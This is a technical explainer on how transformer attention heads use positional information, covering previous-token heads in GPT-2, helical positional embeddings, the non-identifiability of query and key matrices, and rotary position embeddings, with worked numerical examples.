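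To test the explanation, Yedidia kept the original table but prevented every fifth position from attending to the one before it in layers 0 to 3. This disrupted the attention pattern of head 4.11 in layer 4, so the head relies on information that passes between adjacent tokens in earlier layers. The intervention doesn't show which earlier heads matter, because it affects both the uniform heads and the early previous-token heads.

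Experiments on models without positional embeddings support part of this account. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* found that internal vectors at nearby positions can be more similar than those far apart, even in randomly initialised models. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) found that a causal model without positional encodings could learn a bias towards the beginning of a sequence but not towards the end, so the mask didn't act as a full positional code. In Yedidia's experiment, GPT-2 still had the coarse helix as well as the mask.

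### Positional information after the first layers

Heads in layer 2 receive a modified version of the original positional embeddings. To isolate it, Yedidia ran GPT-2 on a single token repeated 1,024 times and subtracted the mean residual vector at each layer. The remaining vectors varied only with position and were almost the same whichever token filled the prompt. Yedidia calls them extended positional embeddings.

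At layer 2, the positions again form a helix, but a different one from the original. The three-dimensional subspaces that best capture the two helices are nearly the same, with principal angles of 8, 9 and 10 degrees (the cosine of 10 degrees is 0.98), but the positions follow quite different curves within them. An analysis of head 2.2 that used the original embeddings would therefore multiply M by the wrong vectors.

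In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) provide causal evidence of the same kind of rewriting. They studied the attention sink, the tendency of many heads to put much of their attention on the first token. In GPT-2, a feed-forward network follows the attention heads in each layer, and the first of these networks transforms the positional embeddings. Swapping the transformed positional signals of the first two positions reduced attention to the first token to 6% of its normal level, while swapping the raw embeddings left it at 99%. Later layers evidently depend on the transformed signal, at least for the attention sink.

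### Newer tokens, minus the current one

Yedidia examined head 2.2's raw scores, before the causal mask and the softmax. Near the main diagonal, the scores rise towards newer tokens, even past the current position. But the scores on the diagonal itself are much lower than those around it. The mask removes the future tokens and the low diagonal scores effectively remove the current one, so the newest remaining token is the previous one.

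The dip comes from content, because head 2.2 gives low scores to keys whose token matches the query's, and every token matches itself. This also explains a characteristic error that occurs when the same token appears twice in a row. The head suppresses the previous token along with the current one, so its previous-token pattern breaks down.

The rising scores come from position. Yedidia describes the head's query as tangent to the helix, so that it points along the curve in the direction of later positions. On a circle, a quarter turn backwards does this. With M = −J,

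p_iᵀ M p_j = −sin(ωΔ)

Close to the query, this score falls by about ω per token as the key moves further back, whereas with a rotation by one token, the score drops by only ω²/2 from the peak to its neighbours. For the previous token to get ten times the attention of the token before it, a plane with 512 tokens per turn needs a scale of about 190 with this score, compared with 31,000 with the rotation. At a scale of 190, the current token has a positional advantage of 2.3 over the previous token. The penalty on the current token must exceed 2.3 for the previous token to get more attention, and must reach 4.6 for it to get ten times as much.

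The larger differences should make the tangent method more robust, as Yedidia also argues. Token embeddings and other signals leak into the positional directions, so a head that relies on very small differences would often attend to the wrong token.

The antisymmetric part of M has opposite signs in the two mechanisms. For a one-token rotation, it is sin(ω) J, which raises the scores of older tokens just enough to move the peak from the current token to the previous one. For the tangent method, it is −J, which favours newer tokens and would put the peak a quarter turn into the future without the mask. Scores could also rise towards newer tokens because of a term that depends only on the key's position and increases steadily, like the one Kamoda and colleagues found in some first-layer heads.

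This account may also explain why the position-position term peaks at Δ = 0 instead of Δ = 1 in many of the GPT-2 heads Song and Zhong examined. In a head like 2.2, position would account for the general preference for recent tokens, and content would exclude the current token. Neither the position-only score nor the content-only score would peak at the previous token.

### Head 4.11 and the earlier heads

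To see how common previous-token heads are, Yedidia averaged the attention patterns of all 144 heads along their diagonals. Δ = 1 had the highest average in 69 heads, but most of these also attended substantially to other offsets. In heads 2.2 and 3.3, the second-highest diagonal had about a third as much attention as the highest, while in head 4.11 it had only 1% as much. Attention to the first token lies in a column and is spread over all the diagonals, so it has little effect on this ranking.

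Six early heads, 1.0, 2.2, 2.4, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.7, have low scores along the main diagonal. Head 4.11 instead has a line of high scores at Δ = 1, and a further experiment suggests that this has a different cause from the one-token rotation that would also produce it. Yedidia averaged the extended positional embeddings in groups of ten immediately before a head's layer. This severely damaged head 2.2's pattern but hardly affected head 4.11's. The mask could not restore the order before head 2.2 read the averaged vectors, so head 2.2 needs fine positional information. Head 4.11 needs little of it because it relies on information that earlier previous-token heads have left in the residual stream.

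Head 4.11 could find the previous token by matching content. If an early head has copied information about token i − 1 into the residual stream at i, head 4.11's query at i could contain that token's identity and match the key at i − 1. This would also explain why head 4.11 has difficulty with repeated tokens. If tokens i and i − 1 are the same, both keys match the query equally well. Earlier copies of the token would also match, so the head would still need some rough positional information. Yedidia's experiments don't test this explanation directly.

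Yedidia tested whether the head's output matters. In a prompt that asked GPT-2 to repeat "ninja turtle pirate", the model gave "turtle" a 99% probability after "ninja". Yedidia then changed head 4.11's attention so that "pirate" drew its previous-token information from "ninja", and doubled the head's output. The probability of "pirate" rose to 65%, and "turtle" fell to 26%. Without the doubling, the probabilities barely changed, which Yedidia suggests is because later heads also use the outputs of the early previous-token heads, which had not changed. The result is good evidence that head 4.11 can influence copying, but weaker evidence of how much the model normally depends on it.

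### Separating the mechanisms with raw scores

An attention pattern after the mask may not show which mechanism produced it. The next table compares two hypothetical heads for a query with eight earlier tokens, all different. The rotation head uses ω = 0.5 and a scale of 19. The recency head's score falls by 2 per token of distance, and by another 5 if the query and key tokens match. Scores are relative to the score at Δ = 1.

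| Δ | Rotation: score | Rotation: attention | Recency: score | Recency: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −17.7 | 0 | +6 | 0 |
| −1 | −8.7 | 0 | +4 | 0 |
| 0 | −2.3 | 0.08 | −3 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 2 | −2.3 | 0.08 | −2 | 0.11 |
| 3 | −8.7 | 0.00 | −4 | 0.02 |

Both heads put more than four-fifths of their attention on the previous token, but they score the hidden future tokens differently. With rotation, the scores fall away from the peak for future tokens just as they do for older ones, while with recency the future tokens get the highest scores.

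Researchers can calculate these scores as x_iᵀ M x_j for every pair, including those with j > i. The model never uses the scores for future tokens, so training does not directly keep them low. They are useful because they show what M does without the mask.

In a second test, the previous token is the same as the current one. The rotation head's pattern doesn't change, but the recency head's attention to the previous token falls from 0.83 to 0.03, and most of its attention moves to the token two back. Removing the tokens would leave the rotation head's peak at Δ = 1 and move the recency head's peak to Δ = 0.

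By these tests, Farrell's head L0H3 is closer to rotation and GPT-2's head 2.2 is closer to recency. However, the position-only scores for L0H3 stop at the current token. Scores for later tokens would show whether the head distinguishes back from forward or has a second peak one token ahead, as a symmetric M would produce. Head 4.11 shows that a peak at Δ = 1 in the raw scores doesn't prove a positional rotation. In later layers, the test also requires disrupting the positional information and checking whether the peak disappears.

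### Aligned curves in a larger model

The clearest measured case of a head aligning two curves at an offset comes from a study of line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku, first described by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic in October 2025. The model needs the line width as well as the character count. They found that newline tokens encode the width of the line they end, along a second curve like the one for the count.

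For each quantity, they trained one linear probe per value from 1 to 150, then compared the probes' directions. In the residual stream, the probe for a count of i was most similar to the probe for a width of i, but the cosine similarity never exceeded about 0.25. They then multiplied the count probes by W_Q and the width probes by W_K from an attention head that helps detect the end of a line. After this, the maximum similarity was about 1, and each count aligned with a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer produced almost no structure, so projection into a smaller space alone doesn't create the alignment.

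For example, a head with an offset of five characters would match a count of 75 to a line width of 80, so it would attend most to the earlier newline when five characters remained. The same offset would work for lines of other widths. The principle is the same as for g(Δ − k), except that the offset is in characters and the head aligns two different curves instead of moving one curve along itself.

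Several heads use different offsets. Of three heads compared, one kept the curves aligned, one matched each count to a larger width and one matched each count to a smaller width. Each head's attention to the newline peaked at a different distance from the end of the line, as the alignment of the probes had predicted. A single head's output can be ambiguous about this distance. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a head whose output is similar with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. The outputs of heads with other offsets vary most over different ranges, so the combined output distinguishes the distances.

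The combined output also affects the model's predictions. Deleting the subspace that represents the number of characters remaining increased the prediction error substantially only when the next token was a newline. Replacing the estimate of that number with a different one changed whether the model broke the line.

Gurnee and colleagues also show that a curve with ringing can still have a useful rotation. When each point around a circle resembles only its neighbours, the linear map that carries every point to the next still works after the projection that introduces the ringing. Tightly curved embeddings don't generally have such a map, but the curve for character counts in Claude has one, at least approximately.

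T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for similar representations of character count in models with public weights. A linear probe recovered the count well from Gemma 2 9B (R² = 0.87), Qwen3 8B (0.85) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.79), but much less well from GPT-2 (0.36). The probe worked best at later layers than in Claude, usually between layers 3 and 6.

In Llama, the angle in the plane of the first two principal components increased almost linearly with the count, covering about 290 degrees over a 150-character line. This is only weak evidence of a rotation, because the first two components of a long random walk in many dimensions would also sweep about 230 degrees around the origin in one direction. T-Tech did not examine whether any head's query and key matrices align the count with the line width, so the result suggests that other models have the curves, but not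 yet that their heads use them as Claude's do.

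## Is the offset applied to the query or to the key?

The positional score of a head that looks back k tokens by rotation, p_iᵀ U^k p_j, has two readings. In the first, U^k acts on the key:

p_i · (U^k p_j) = p_i · p_(j+k)

The key moves forward k places and meets the query there. In the second, the rotation acts on the query. The transpose of a rotation is its inverse, so the query moves back k places instead:

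(U^(−k) p_i) · p_j = p_(i−k) · p_j

Both expressions equal g(Δ − k). For example, if a previous-token head uses embeddings on a circle that turn by 0.5 radians per token, a query at position 8 has its embedding at 4.0 radians and a key at position 7 has its embedding at 3.5. Turning the key forward brings both to 4.0, turning the query back brings both to 3.5, and turning each by half as much in opposite directions brings both to 3.75. The score is 1 in all three cases. A commenter on *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* suggested that heads attend to earlier tokens by rotating the positional part of the "query/key vectors", but didn't specify whether the query, the key or both are rotated.

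### Why the scores cannot decide

A head stores W_Q and W_K separately, so it might seem enough to check which of them contains the rotation. But many pairs of matrices have the same product. Let A be any invertible matrix of the head's dimension d, and replace W_Q by A W_Q and W_K by (A⁻¹)ᵀ W_K. Then

(A W_Q)ᵀ (A⁻¹)ᵀ W_K = W_Qᵀ Aᵀ (Aᵀ)⁻¹ W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K = M

The scores, the attention weights and the model's predictions all stay the same for every text. If the head also adds constants (biases) to its queries and keys, A and (A⁻¹)ᵀ have to act on those too. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, proves both results and counts d² free parameters per head. For a head in GPT-2 small, that is 4,096 of the 98,304 entries in W_Q and W_K, or one in 24.

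This freedom lets us move the rotation between the query and the key without changing the head's attention scores. Suppose for simplicity that W_Q is the identity and W_K = U^k, and choose A = U^(−k). Since A is orthogonal, (A⁻¹)ᵀ = A. The new query matrix is U^(−k) and the new key matrix is U^(−k) U^k, the identity, so the rotation is now in the query.

If W_Q and W_K have full rank, no other changes preserve M. Any other pair with the same product must have the same row spaces, so it has the form A W_Q and B W_K with A and B invertible. The products agree only if AᵀB is the identity, so B = (A⁻¹)ᵀ. M therefore contains everything we can learn about the two matrices from the scores, and it does not specify whether the rotation is applied to the query or to the key.

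A head's 64-dimensional query-key space has no axes of its own, so the key can be called "turned" only relative to the query. The weights align the two so that a query at position i has its largest positional dot product with the key at i − k.

### Equal sizes are not enough

An extra rule might pick out one pair of matrices. An obvious one is to require equal sizes, since doubling W_Q and halving W_K changes nothing in M. A strict version of the rule is

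W_Q W_Qᵀ = W_K W_Kᵀ

For a given M, the sum of the squared weights is smallest when W_Q W_Qᵀ = W_K W_Kᵀ, so a penalty on large weights favours this equality. But any orthogonal A turns the two sides into A W_Q W_Qᵀ Aᵀ and A W_K W_Kᵀ Aᵀ, which are still equal. The penalty therefore doesn't rule out any orthogonal A, including the one that moved the rotation from the key to the query. In 64 dimensions, that leaves 2,016 free parameters.

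Morrow also gives a more specific rule, based on the singular value decomposition of M. If the singular values all differ, the decomposition determines both matrices except for the signs and order of their rows. But a rotation stretches both directions of its plane equally, so its singular values come in equal pairs. The decomposition still holds if the query and key are rotated together by any angle within each plane. The rule therefore does not determine the two matrices for rotations, which is the case where it is needed.

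A trained model stores one particular W_Q and W_K. Morrow proves that gradient descent with infinitely small steps never changes W_Q W_Qᵀ − W_K W_Kᵀ, so any imbalance between the two matrices comes from the random starting weights. In experiments with a small character-level model trained on Shakespeare, plain gradient descent kept this difference nearly constant. AdamW, a more elaborate optimizer, did not, and some heads ended up with larger query weights and others with larger key weights. Morrow then repeated the AdamW run, replacing each head's matrices every 200 steps with a balanced pair that had the same product, and the overall loss did not change. The way a head divides M between its two matrices therefore reflects its starting weights and optimizer, and can't be used to infer its mechanism.

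The same problem affects comparisons between heads. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020), in *Multi-Head Attention*, note that two heads whose query and key matrices differ by a common rotation compute identical scores, and they compare the products of the matrices for this reason. (RoPE, and designs in which several heads share their keys, restrict A but do not remove the freedom.)

### The last position

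*Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* contains a tentative argument that the offset is applied to the key. In Farrell's plot, the last position, 1,023, lies off the helix and near (0, 0). Farrell suggests that this position's embedding may not matter in the way that others do, and that this may indicate that the key is rotated forward, but adds that the idea may not make sense.

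The argument is brief, but it may depend on the last position, 1,023. A head that turns keys forward would move the key there to position 1,024, which doesn't exist, so it doesn't matter if the embedding at 1,023 is irregular. But a head that turns queries back needs a regular embedding at 1,023 to reach 1,022.

But position 1,023 also supplies a query in the first case. For that query to attend to the previous token, U p_1022 has to match p_1023. In the second case, U⁻¹ p_1023 has to match p_1022, which is the same condition, so an irregular p_1023 would disrupt the last token's attention to the previous token either way. The same reasoning would also imply that the head turns queries if it were applied to the other end of the context. Position 0 is an outlier in this model too, and a query turned back from position 0 would land on position −1, which doesn't exist either.

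A simpler explanation is a lack of training, which Kamoda and colleagues suggest for GPT-2's odd last embedding. If each training window contains 1,024 tokens and the targets come from the same window, p_1023 can influence only the output at position 1,023, which has no target. Its gradient is then exactly zero through both the query and the key. The embedding would keep its random starting direction, and any weight decay applied to it would shrink it towards zero.

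Under this convention, position 1,022 is a key at Δ = 1 only for the query at 1,023, which has no target. By the argument for the key, p_1022 should therefore be free to be irregular too. But Farrell identifies only position 1,023 as lying off the curve. Position 1,022 does have a target as a query, so being trained as a query was apparently enough to put an embedding on the helix.

All this depends on how the windows were cut. Some training programs load one extra token so that the last position also has a target, and Farrell's post doesn't say whether this model's did. The zero gradient is therefore only a plausible inference.

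The plot is consistent with p_1023 being untrained but doesn't prove it. A better check would be the cosine similarity between p_1023 and p_1022, which should be close to zero if p_1023 is untrained. An even better test would be to train the same small model on windows of 1,025 tokens, using the last token only as a target. If the missing target is the cause, p_1023 should then lie on the helix.

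### Terms that belong to one side

Although the rotation has no definite side, other parts of the score do, and the softmax treats the two sides differently. Let the score be r_ij + a_i + b_j, where a_i depends only on the query and b_j only on the key. The attention weight is

exp(r_ij + a_i + b_j) / Σ_l exp(r_il + a_i + b_l) = exp(r_ij) exp(b_j) / Σ_l exp(r_il) exp(b_l)

The query's factor, exp(a_i), appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The key's factor, exp(b_j), remains. If b is 2 higher for one key than for another, that difference multiplies the ratio of their weights by e², or about 7.4, for every query that can attend to both.

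Biases are the simplest example. The constant b_Q that a head adds to its queries contributes b_Qᵀ W_K x_j to the attention score, which depends only on the key. The constant b_K that it adds to its keys contributes x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ b_K, which depends only on the query and so cancels in the softmax. Cordonnier and colleagues concluded that the key bias can always be left out. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, also proved it redundant and checked their analysis in experiments on language modelling, understanding and generation.

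When the residual vectors contain positional embeddings, the query bias adds a preference for certain absolute positions, b_Qᵀ W_K p_j, to the attention score. If this term rises by a constant amount per token, it is equivalent to a penalty on distance, as in the GPT-2 heads that Kamoda and colleagues examined. Otherwise, the preference remains tied to particular positions. In a map of the attention weights, with a row for each query and a column for each key, it appears as vertical stripes, whereas a preference for an offset appears as a diagonal.

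*Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (Herr, Spadaro and Tartaglione, 2026) found clear stripes of this kind in a vision transformer, where attention in the deeper layers concentrates on a few columns. Herr and colleagues gave every head a key-only term, a learned scalar computed from each key's token representation. Although it was not explicitly trained to do so, the scalar came to approximate the average score of its column, more closely in deeper layers. This shows that a trained network can put much of its attention pattern into a term that does not depend on the query. It is not evidence of a preference for positions, because the scalar depends on the token's whole representation. The paper also cites a finding by Gu and colleagues that attention sinks in language models behave like a constant added to certain keys' scores.

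### Changing one side at a time

Because key-only terms survive and query-only terms don't, removing position from the keys should have a different effect from removing it from the queries. In a first-layer head, removing p_j from the keys leaves

t_iᵀ M t_j + p_iᵀ M t_j

Neither term depends on where the key is. The query's position can still affect which tokens the head prefers, but no place in the text has an advantage. Removing p_i from the queries instead leaves

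t_iᵀ M t_j + t_iᵀ M p_j

along with the query-bias term. The offset no longer matters, except for the straight-line case, but preferences for absolute positions survive.

This helps with an unresolved question about GPT-2's recency heads. Their scores could rise towards newer tokens because M rotates the embeddings by a quarter circle, or because a term that depends only on the key increases along the text. Only the first mechanism needs the query's position.

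A variant gives every query the embedding of one fixed position, such as p_500. A head that rotates by one token should then attend to position 499 from every later position, so the diagonal in its attention pattern becomes a vertical stripe. The following table gives the predicted positional preference of three hypothetical heads, before the causal mask and ignoring any suppression of the current token.

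| Change to the positional embeddings | Rotation by one token | Quarter turn | Key-only slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Peak at Δ = 1 | Newer tokens | Newer tokens |
| Remove from keys | None | None | None |
| Remove from queries | None | None | Newer tokens |
| Give every query p_500 | Peak at position 499 | Peak a quarter turn after 500 | Newer tokens |
| Move queries one place later | Peak at Δ = 0 | Newer tokens | Newer tokens |
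| Move keys one place later | Peak at Δ = 2 | Newer tokens | Newer tokens |

(The entries for "newer tokens" describe positions near the query, since the quarter turn's scores eventually fall again.)

None of these tests can show whether the rotation is in W_Q or W_K. The predictions depend on M and the query bias's contribution, and the replacement by A changes neither. The last two rows look as if they might help, because moving the queries and moving the keys have opposite effects. But the opposite signs come from the definition of Δ as query position minus key position. Moving every query one place later has the same effect as moving every key one place earlier:

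p_(i+1)ᵀ U^k p_j = p_iᵀ U^k p_(j−1)

This holds whichever matrix contains the rotation.

A real experiment would have to alter only the copy of the residual vector that feeds W_Q or W_K, because the head's values use the same vector. Deleting a positional embedding also makes the content terms larger, because LayerNorm then divides them by a smaller number. Substituting another position's embedding of similar length, as in the p_500 test, largely avoids this. In later layers, the experiment would have to replace the transformed positional signal that reaches the head, because the original embedding no longer describes it.

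Published experiments have come close to this test but haven't run it. The position-only and token-only runs in *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* changed the queries and keys together. Tsai and colleagues changed only the values, training four designs on translation and text prediction with and without position in them. Leaving position out of the values gave slightly better results in all eight comparisons. Position therefore seems to matter mainly through the attention scores, but the experiment doesn't separate the query's contribution from the key's.

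### Architectures that separate the terms

Some designs avoid part of the problem by giving position its own term in the score. In 2018, Shaw and colleagues introduced a learned vector for each offset, which the head multiplies by the query. Transformer-XL (Dai and colleagues, 2019) uses sines and cosines of the offset, with weights that depend on the query's token. Both designs put the offset on the key's side, because the query contributes only its content. This choice is partly notational, since moving an invertible matrix between the query's weights and everything they multiply leaves the score unchanged.

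Tsai and colleagues compared these designs with ordinary added embeddings and with their own design, which has separate matrices for content and position. They measured German-to-English translation by BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations (higher is better), and text prediction by perplexity (lower is better).

| Treatment of position | Translation (BLEU) | Text prediction (perplexity) |
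|---|---|---|
| None | 14.47 | 30.92 |
| Added to the token embeddings | 33.98 | 30.97 |
| Learned vector per offset (Shaw) | 34.12 | 27.56 |
| Sines and cosines of the offset (Transformer-XL) | 33.62 | 24.10 |
| Separate content and position terms (Tsai) | 34.71 | 24.28 |

Added embeddings were necessary for translation but gave no benefit in text prediction, where the causal mask already provides some order information. The three other designs were clearly better at text prediction, but they differ from added embeddings in several ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much any one term contributes. Each figure also comes from the best of five training runs, so the gap between 24.10 and 24.28 is too small to interpret.

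The design by Tsai and colleagues is the most relevant to the question of sides, because it uses the same matrix, W_T, for the positions of the query and the key. Neither can then turn relative to the other. Its positional score is the dot product of W_T p_i and W_T p_j, and since the squared distance between these vectors can't be negative,

2 (W_T p_i) · (W_T p_j) ≤ |W_T p_i|² + |W_T p_j|²

The right-hand side is the sum of each position's score with itself. So if the previous token's score is higher than the current token's, |W_T p_(i−1)| must be greater than |W_T p_i|. Position alone can favour the previous token throughout a text only if these lengths keep falling as i increases. If the score depends only on the offset, all the lengths are equal, and no offset can score higher than Δ = 0. The design nevertheless did about as well as Transformer-XL, whose positional term can peak at any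 offset. Tsai and colleagues did not examine individual heads, so it isn't clear whether the model worked without previous-token heads or implemented them in some other way.

Ke and colleagues kept a position-position term but dropped the two cross terms. They based this design, TUPE, on their observation that the cross terms in BERT look nearly uniform. The positional term has its own query and key matrices, separate from those of the content-content term, so its A can be chosen freely. Wennberg and Henter summarize the result as showing that attention works better when words and positions occupy separate vector spaces. However, by their count, the separation raises the number of positional parameters in a model of BERT's size from 393,216 to 1,572,864.

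*DeBERTa* did nearly the opposite, keeping the two cross terms and omitting the position-position term. The two designs are compatible because the cross terms TUPE left out would have linked tokens to absolute positions, while DeBERTa's link them to distances, so the attention score for a particular word can be higher at a particular offset.

Wennberg and Henter also tried adding their learned functions of the offset to ALBERT's attention scores without removing its position embeddings. With the most flexible version of the function, the median score rose on seven of eight language tasks (from 83.8% to 84.8% on MNLI, for example) and stayed the same on the eighth. The number added to each attention score depends only on the offset, so this added preference is applied to neither the query nor the key.

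## How do rotary position embeddings change the analysis?

Models that use RoPE rotate the queries and keys in every layer by known angles, so there is no Gram matrix to calculate and no shift rotation to estimate. The remaining measurements for each head are how strongly it uses each rotation and the angles of its queries and keys before rotation.

### The score as a sum of cosines

RoPE divides the d coordinates of a query or key into d/2 pairs, the rotary planes. In plane l, it turns the vector by θ_l radians for each position in the text. The usual frequencies are

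θ_l = b^(−2(l − 1)/d), for l = 1, …, d/2

With the common base b = 10,000, the fastest plane turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian.

Suppose that in plane l the query has length |q_l| and starts at angle u_l, while the key has length |k_l| and starts at angle v_l. At positions i and j, RoPE turns them to u_l + θ_l i and v_l + θ_l j. Their dot product in this plane is the product of the lengths and the cosine of the angle between them:

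|q_l| |k_l| cos(θ_l i + u_l − θ_l j − v_l) = A_l cos(θ_l Δ + φ_l)

The amplitude is A_l = |q_l| |k_l|, and the phase is φ_l = u_l − v_l. The planes are perpendicular, so the whole score is the sum

score = Σ A_l cos(θ_l Δ + φ_l)

A 2021 blog post by the research group EleutherAI, which introduced RoPE to many English-speaking readers, derives the method in the opposite direction. It starts from the requirement that the dot product depend only on the difference between the two positions, then shows that the angle must grow by the same amount at every step. In EleutherAI's tests on models with about 1.4 billion parameters, RoPE reached a perplexity of 8.78, compared with 9.39 for learned positional embeddings and 9.23 for T5's learned numbers.

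The sum of cosines replaces the four-term expansion for added position embeddings. It has no separate position-position term, because every cosine depends on both the offset and the tokens, which determine its amplitude and phase.

For the score to peak at Δ = k, the planes that carry most of the weight need

φ_l ≈ −θ_l k

give or take a full turn. The key must start ahead of the query by the angle that the plane covers in k tokens, which is the same head start that U^k gives the key in a model with added embeddings.

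Fast planes are much more informative about small offsets than slow ones. If a measured phase is wrong by 0.1 radians, the estimated peak moves by a tenth of a token in a plane with θ = 1, but by 100 tokens in one with θ = 0.001. A head that looks back one token needs a phase of −0.001 in the slower plane, which is too small to distinguish from zero in practice.

### Averaging amplitudes and phases

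Amplitudes and phases differ from one pair of tokens to the next. *LLM Biases* (2026) therefore cautions that distance alone does not determine which position a rotary head favours. To get one curve per head, an analyst can average the queries and the keys before the rotation. The score is linear in each, so if the queries and keys at a given offset are independent, its mean is exactly

Σ |q̄_l| |k̄_l| cos(θ_l Δ + φ̄_l)

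where q̄ and k̄ are the mean query and key, and φ̄_l is the angle between them in plane l. This is the rotary counterpart of a head's offset curve. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) uses it on small trained models, and *TriAttention* (2026) uses it to predict which keys a larger model can discard from memory.

The less the vectors vary around their means, the better the curve describes individual scores. *TriAttention* measures this variation by dividing the length of the mean query by the mean length of the queries. In Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the ratio exceeded 0.95 in about 85% of heads. Even at a ratio of 0.95, vectors of equal length typically deviate from their mean by √(1 − 0.95²), or 31%, of their length.

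The predictions were therefore only moderately accurate. The correlation between predicted and actual scores exceeded 0.5 in 53.5% of the heads and 0.9 in only 0.8%. *TriAttention* compared the scores at offsets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which suits judging long-range trends but is a weak test of whether a head can distinguish neighbouring tokens.

### Do scores decay with distance?

A common belief is that RoPE weakens attention between distant tokens. It goes back to the method's original justification, which *CoCA* (2023) writes out. For a given query and key,

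|score(Δ)| ≤ C Σ_j |S_j(Δ)|

where C depends on the query and key, and S_j(Δ) is the sum of j unit vectors at angles θ_1 Δ, …, θ_j Δ. As Δ grows, these unit vectors spread out and partly cancel, so the right-hand side tends to fall. *CoCA* concludes that the score decays too, and *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) says that the cancellation strictly drives its magnitude down.

Neither conclusion follows. A falling upper bound doesn't force down a score that is already well below it. The bound also limits only the score's absolute value, while attention depends on its sign too. When a score moves from −4 to 0, its absolute value falls, but the token gets more attention.

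A head with eight dimensions and the four frequencies of the earlier sinusoidal example illustrates this. Let every amplitude be 1 and compare three keys:

| Δ | Key equal to the query | Key opposite to the query | Key turned ahead by 28 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | −4.00 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 3.54 | −3.54 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 1.96 | −1.96 | 2.16 |
| 6 | 3.78 | −3.78 | 0.39 |
| 28 | 0.06 | −0.06 | 4.00 |
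| 63 | 3.79 | −3.79 | 0.10 |

When the key equals the query, every phase is zero and the score is Σ |q_l|² cos(θ_l Δ). The offset curve of rotating positional embeddings has the same form, and it can look like a steady decay when there are many planes. The opposite key has exactly the reverse trend, and the third key scores highest 28 tokens away.

*Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi et al., 2024) proves the general result behind the last column. For any non-zero query q and any distance r, there is a key whose score is largest at r (Proposition 3.1). The proof sets k = R^r q, where R is the matrix that turns each plane l by θ_l. The score at distance Δ is then Σ |q_l|² cos(θ_l (Δ − r)), and every cosine equals 1 at Δ = r. The score is lower at every other whole-number distance, because π is transcendental and the frequencies are algebraic,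 so no plane turns by an exact multiple of a full turn. The proof does not guarantee that the maximum exceeds the other scores by a useful margin. In a plane with θ = 1, 44 tokens is almost exactly seven turns, so that plane's contribution to the score at r + 44 is only 0.02% below its maximum.

Their Proposition 3.2 shows that if queries and keys are drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution, the expected score is zero at every distance, so it does not decay. This refutes the idea that the rotation alone causes decay. But the standard Gaussian is a poor model of a trained head, because the expected score is zero only as a result of both mean vectors being zero, and the means in Qwen3-8B are far from zero.

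A narrower version of the decay claim is correct. *CoPE* (2026) compares a key that resembles the query with a random key at the same distance. If the components have standard deviation σ, the similar key scores higher by 2σ² Σ cos(θ_l Δ) on average. This advantage declines overall as the distance Δ grows, but not at every step. A head that uses all planes equally to match content will therefore be less able to distinguish distant matches from other tokens.

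Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention* that trained models do favour nearby tokens. They expand each cosine into a cosine part and a sine part and define a coefficient, μ, which is positive when the average cosine part has the same sign as Σ cos(θ_l Δ). In a trained 7-billion-parameter model, μ was positive for all of about 1,000 sampled pairs of positions up to 64,000 tokens apart. They prove that short offsets have a higher average score than very long ones if μ stays above a positive constant, the coefficients of both parts stay bounded, and the base and head dimension are large enough.

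For the base of 500,000 in their main experiments, this theorem compares offsets of 2 and 3 with offsets above 500,000, well beyond the longest text they tested. It also concerns averages, while Barbero and colleagues show what a particular query and key can do, so the two results are compatible.

The measured signs are harder to reconcile. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) reports that queries and keys lie in opposing clusters before the rotation. Most scores are then negative, so attention goes by default to the first token, whose key is close to zero. In long texts, the rotation makes the clusters overlap and some of those scores become positive, which shifts attention to distant tokens. This matches the second column of the table and is the opposite of decay. A positive μ would instead imply mostly positive scores at short range, so it would be safer to measure each head's phases than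 to assume either trend.

### A previous-token head from constant vectors

The condition φ_l = −θ_l k suggests how to build a head that ignores content. Barbero and colleagues give every token the same query, ψ, and the same key. If the key is also ψ, the score is highest at the current token. For a previous-token head, they set every key to Rψ, which turns plane l ahead by θ_l. The score becomes

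Σ |ψ_l|² cos(θ_l (Δ − 1))

and peaks at Δ = 1. Making ψ longer increases the gap between the peak and every other offset, so within a fixed maximum length the attention on the previous token can be as close to 1 as desired.

The construction needs a way to get identical queries from different tokens. Wendler (2025), in *Notes on rotary positional embeddings (RoPE)*, assumes that one coordinate of the residual stream has the same value for every token, either because it is hardcoded or because earlier layers have learned to create it. W_K reads only this coordinate and produces the key (1, 0, 1, 0, …). The query matrix is

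W_Q = α R⁻¹ W_K

where the scale parameter α controls how sharp the head is. The score is α d/2 at the previous token and lower everywhere else.

Wendler built this head with d = 64 for a sequence of 20 tokens, using α = 1, 10 and 100. With a base of 10,000, the current token and the token two back each score about 1.08α lower than the previous token. After the usual division by √64, the previous token gets 1.14 times as much attention as either neighbour at α = 1, 3.9 times as much at α = 10, and over 700,000 times as much at α = 100. Wendler says real previous-token heads usually look like the α = 100 version.

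The four fastest of the 32 planes account for about 90% of the drop from the peak to its neighbours. RoPE's fastest plane turns about 80 times faster than the main circular plane of GPT-2 small's helix. Rotation is therefore a much more practical way to pick out the previous token in a rotary model than in GPT-2 small. The head doesn't have to suppress the current token by its content.

Constant vectors can also come from biases, if the model adds them before the rotation. The product of the two biases is then b_Qᵀ R^(−Δ) b_K, which depends only on the offset. The key bias is also no longer redundant, because its term q_iᵀ R^(−Δ) b_K now differs between keys and doesn't cancel in the softmax.

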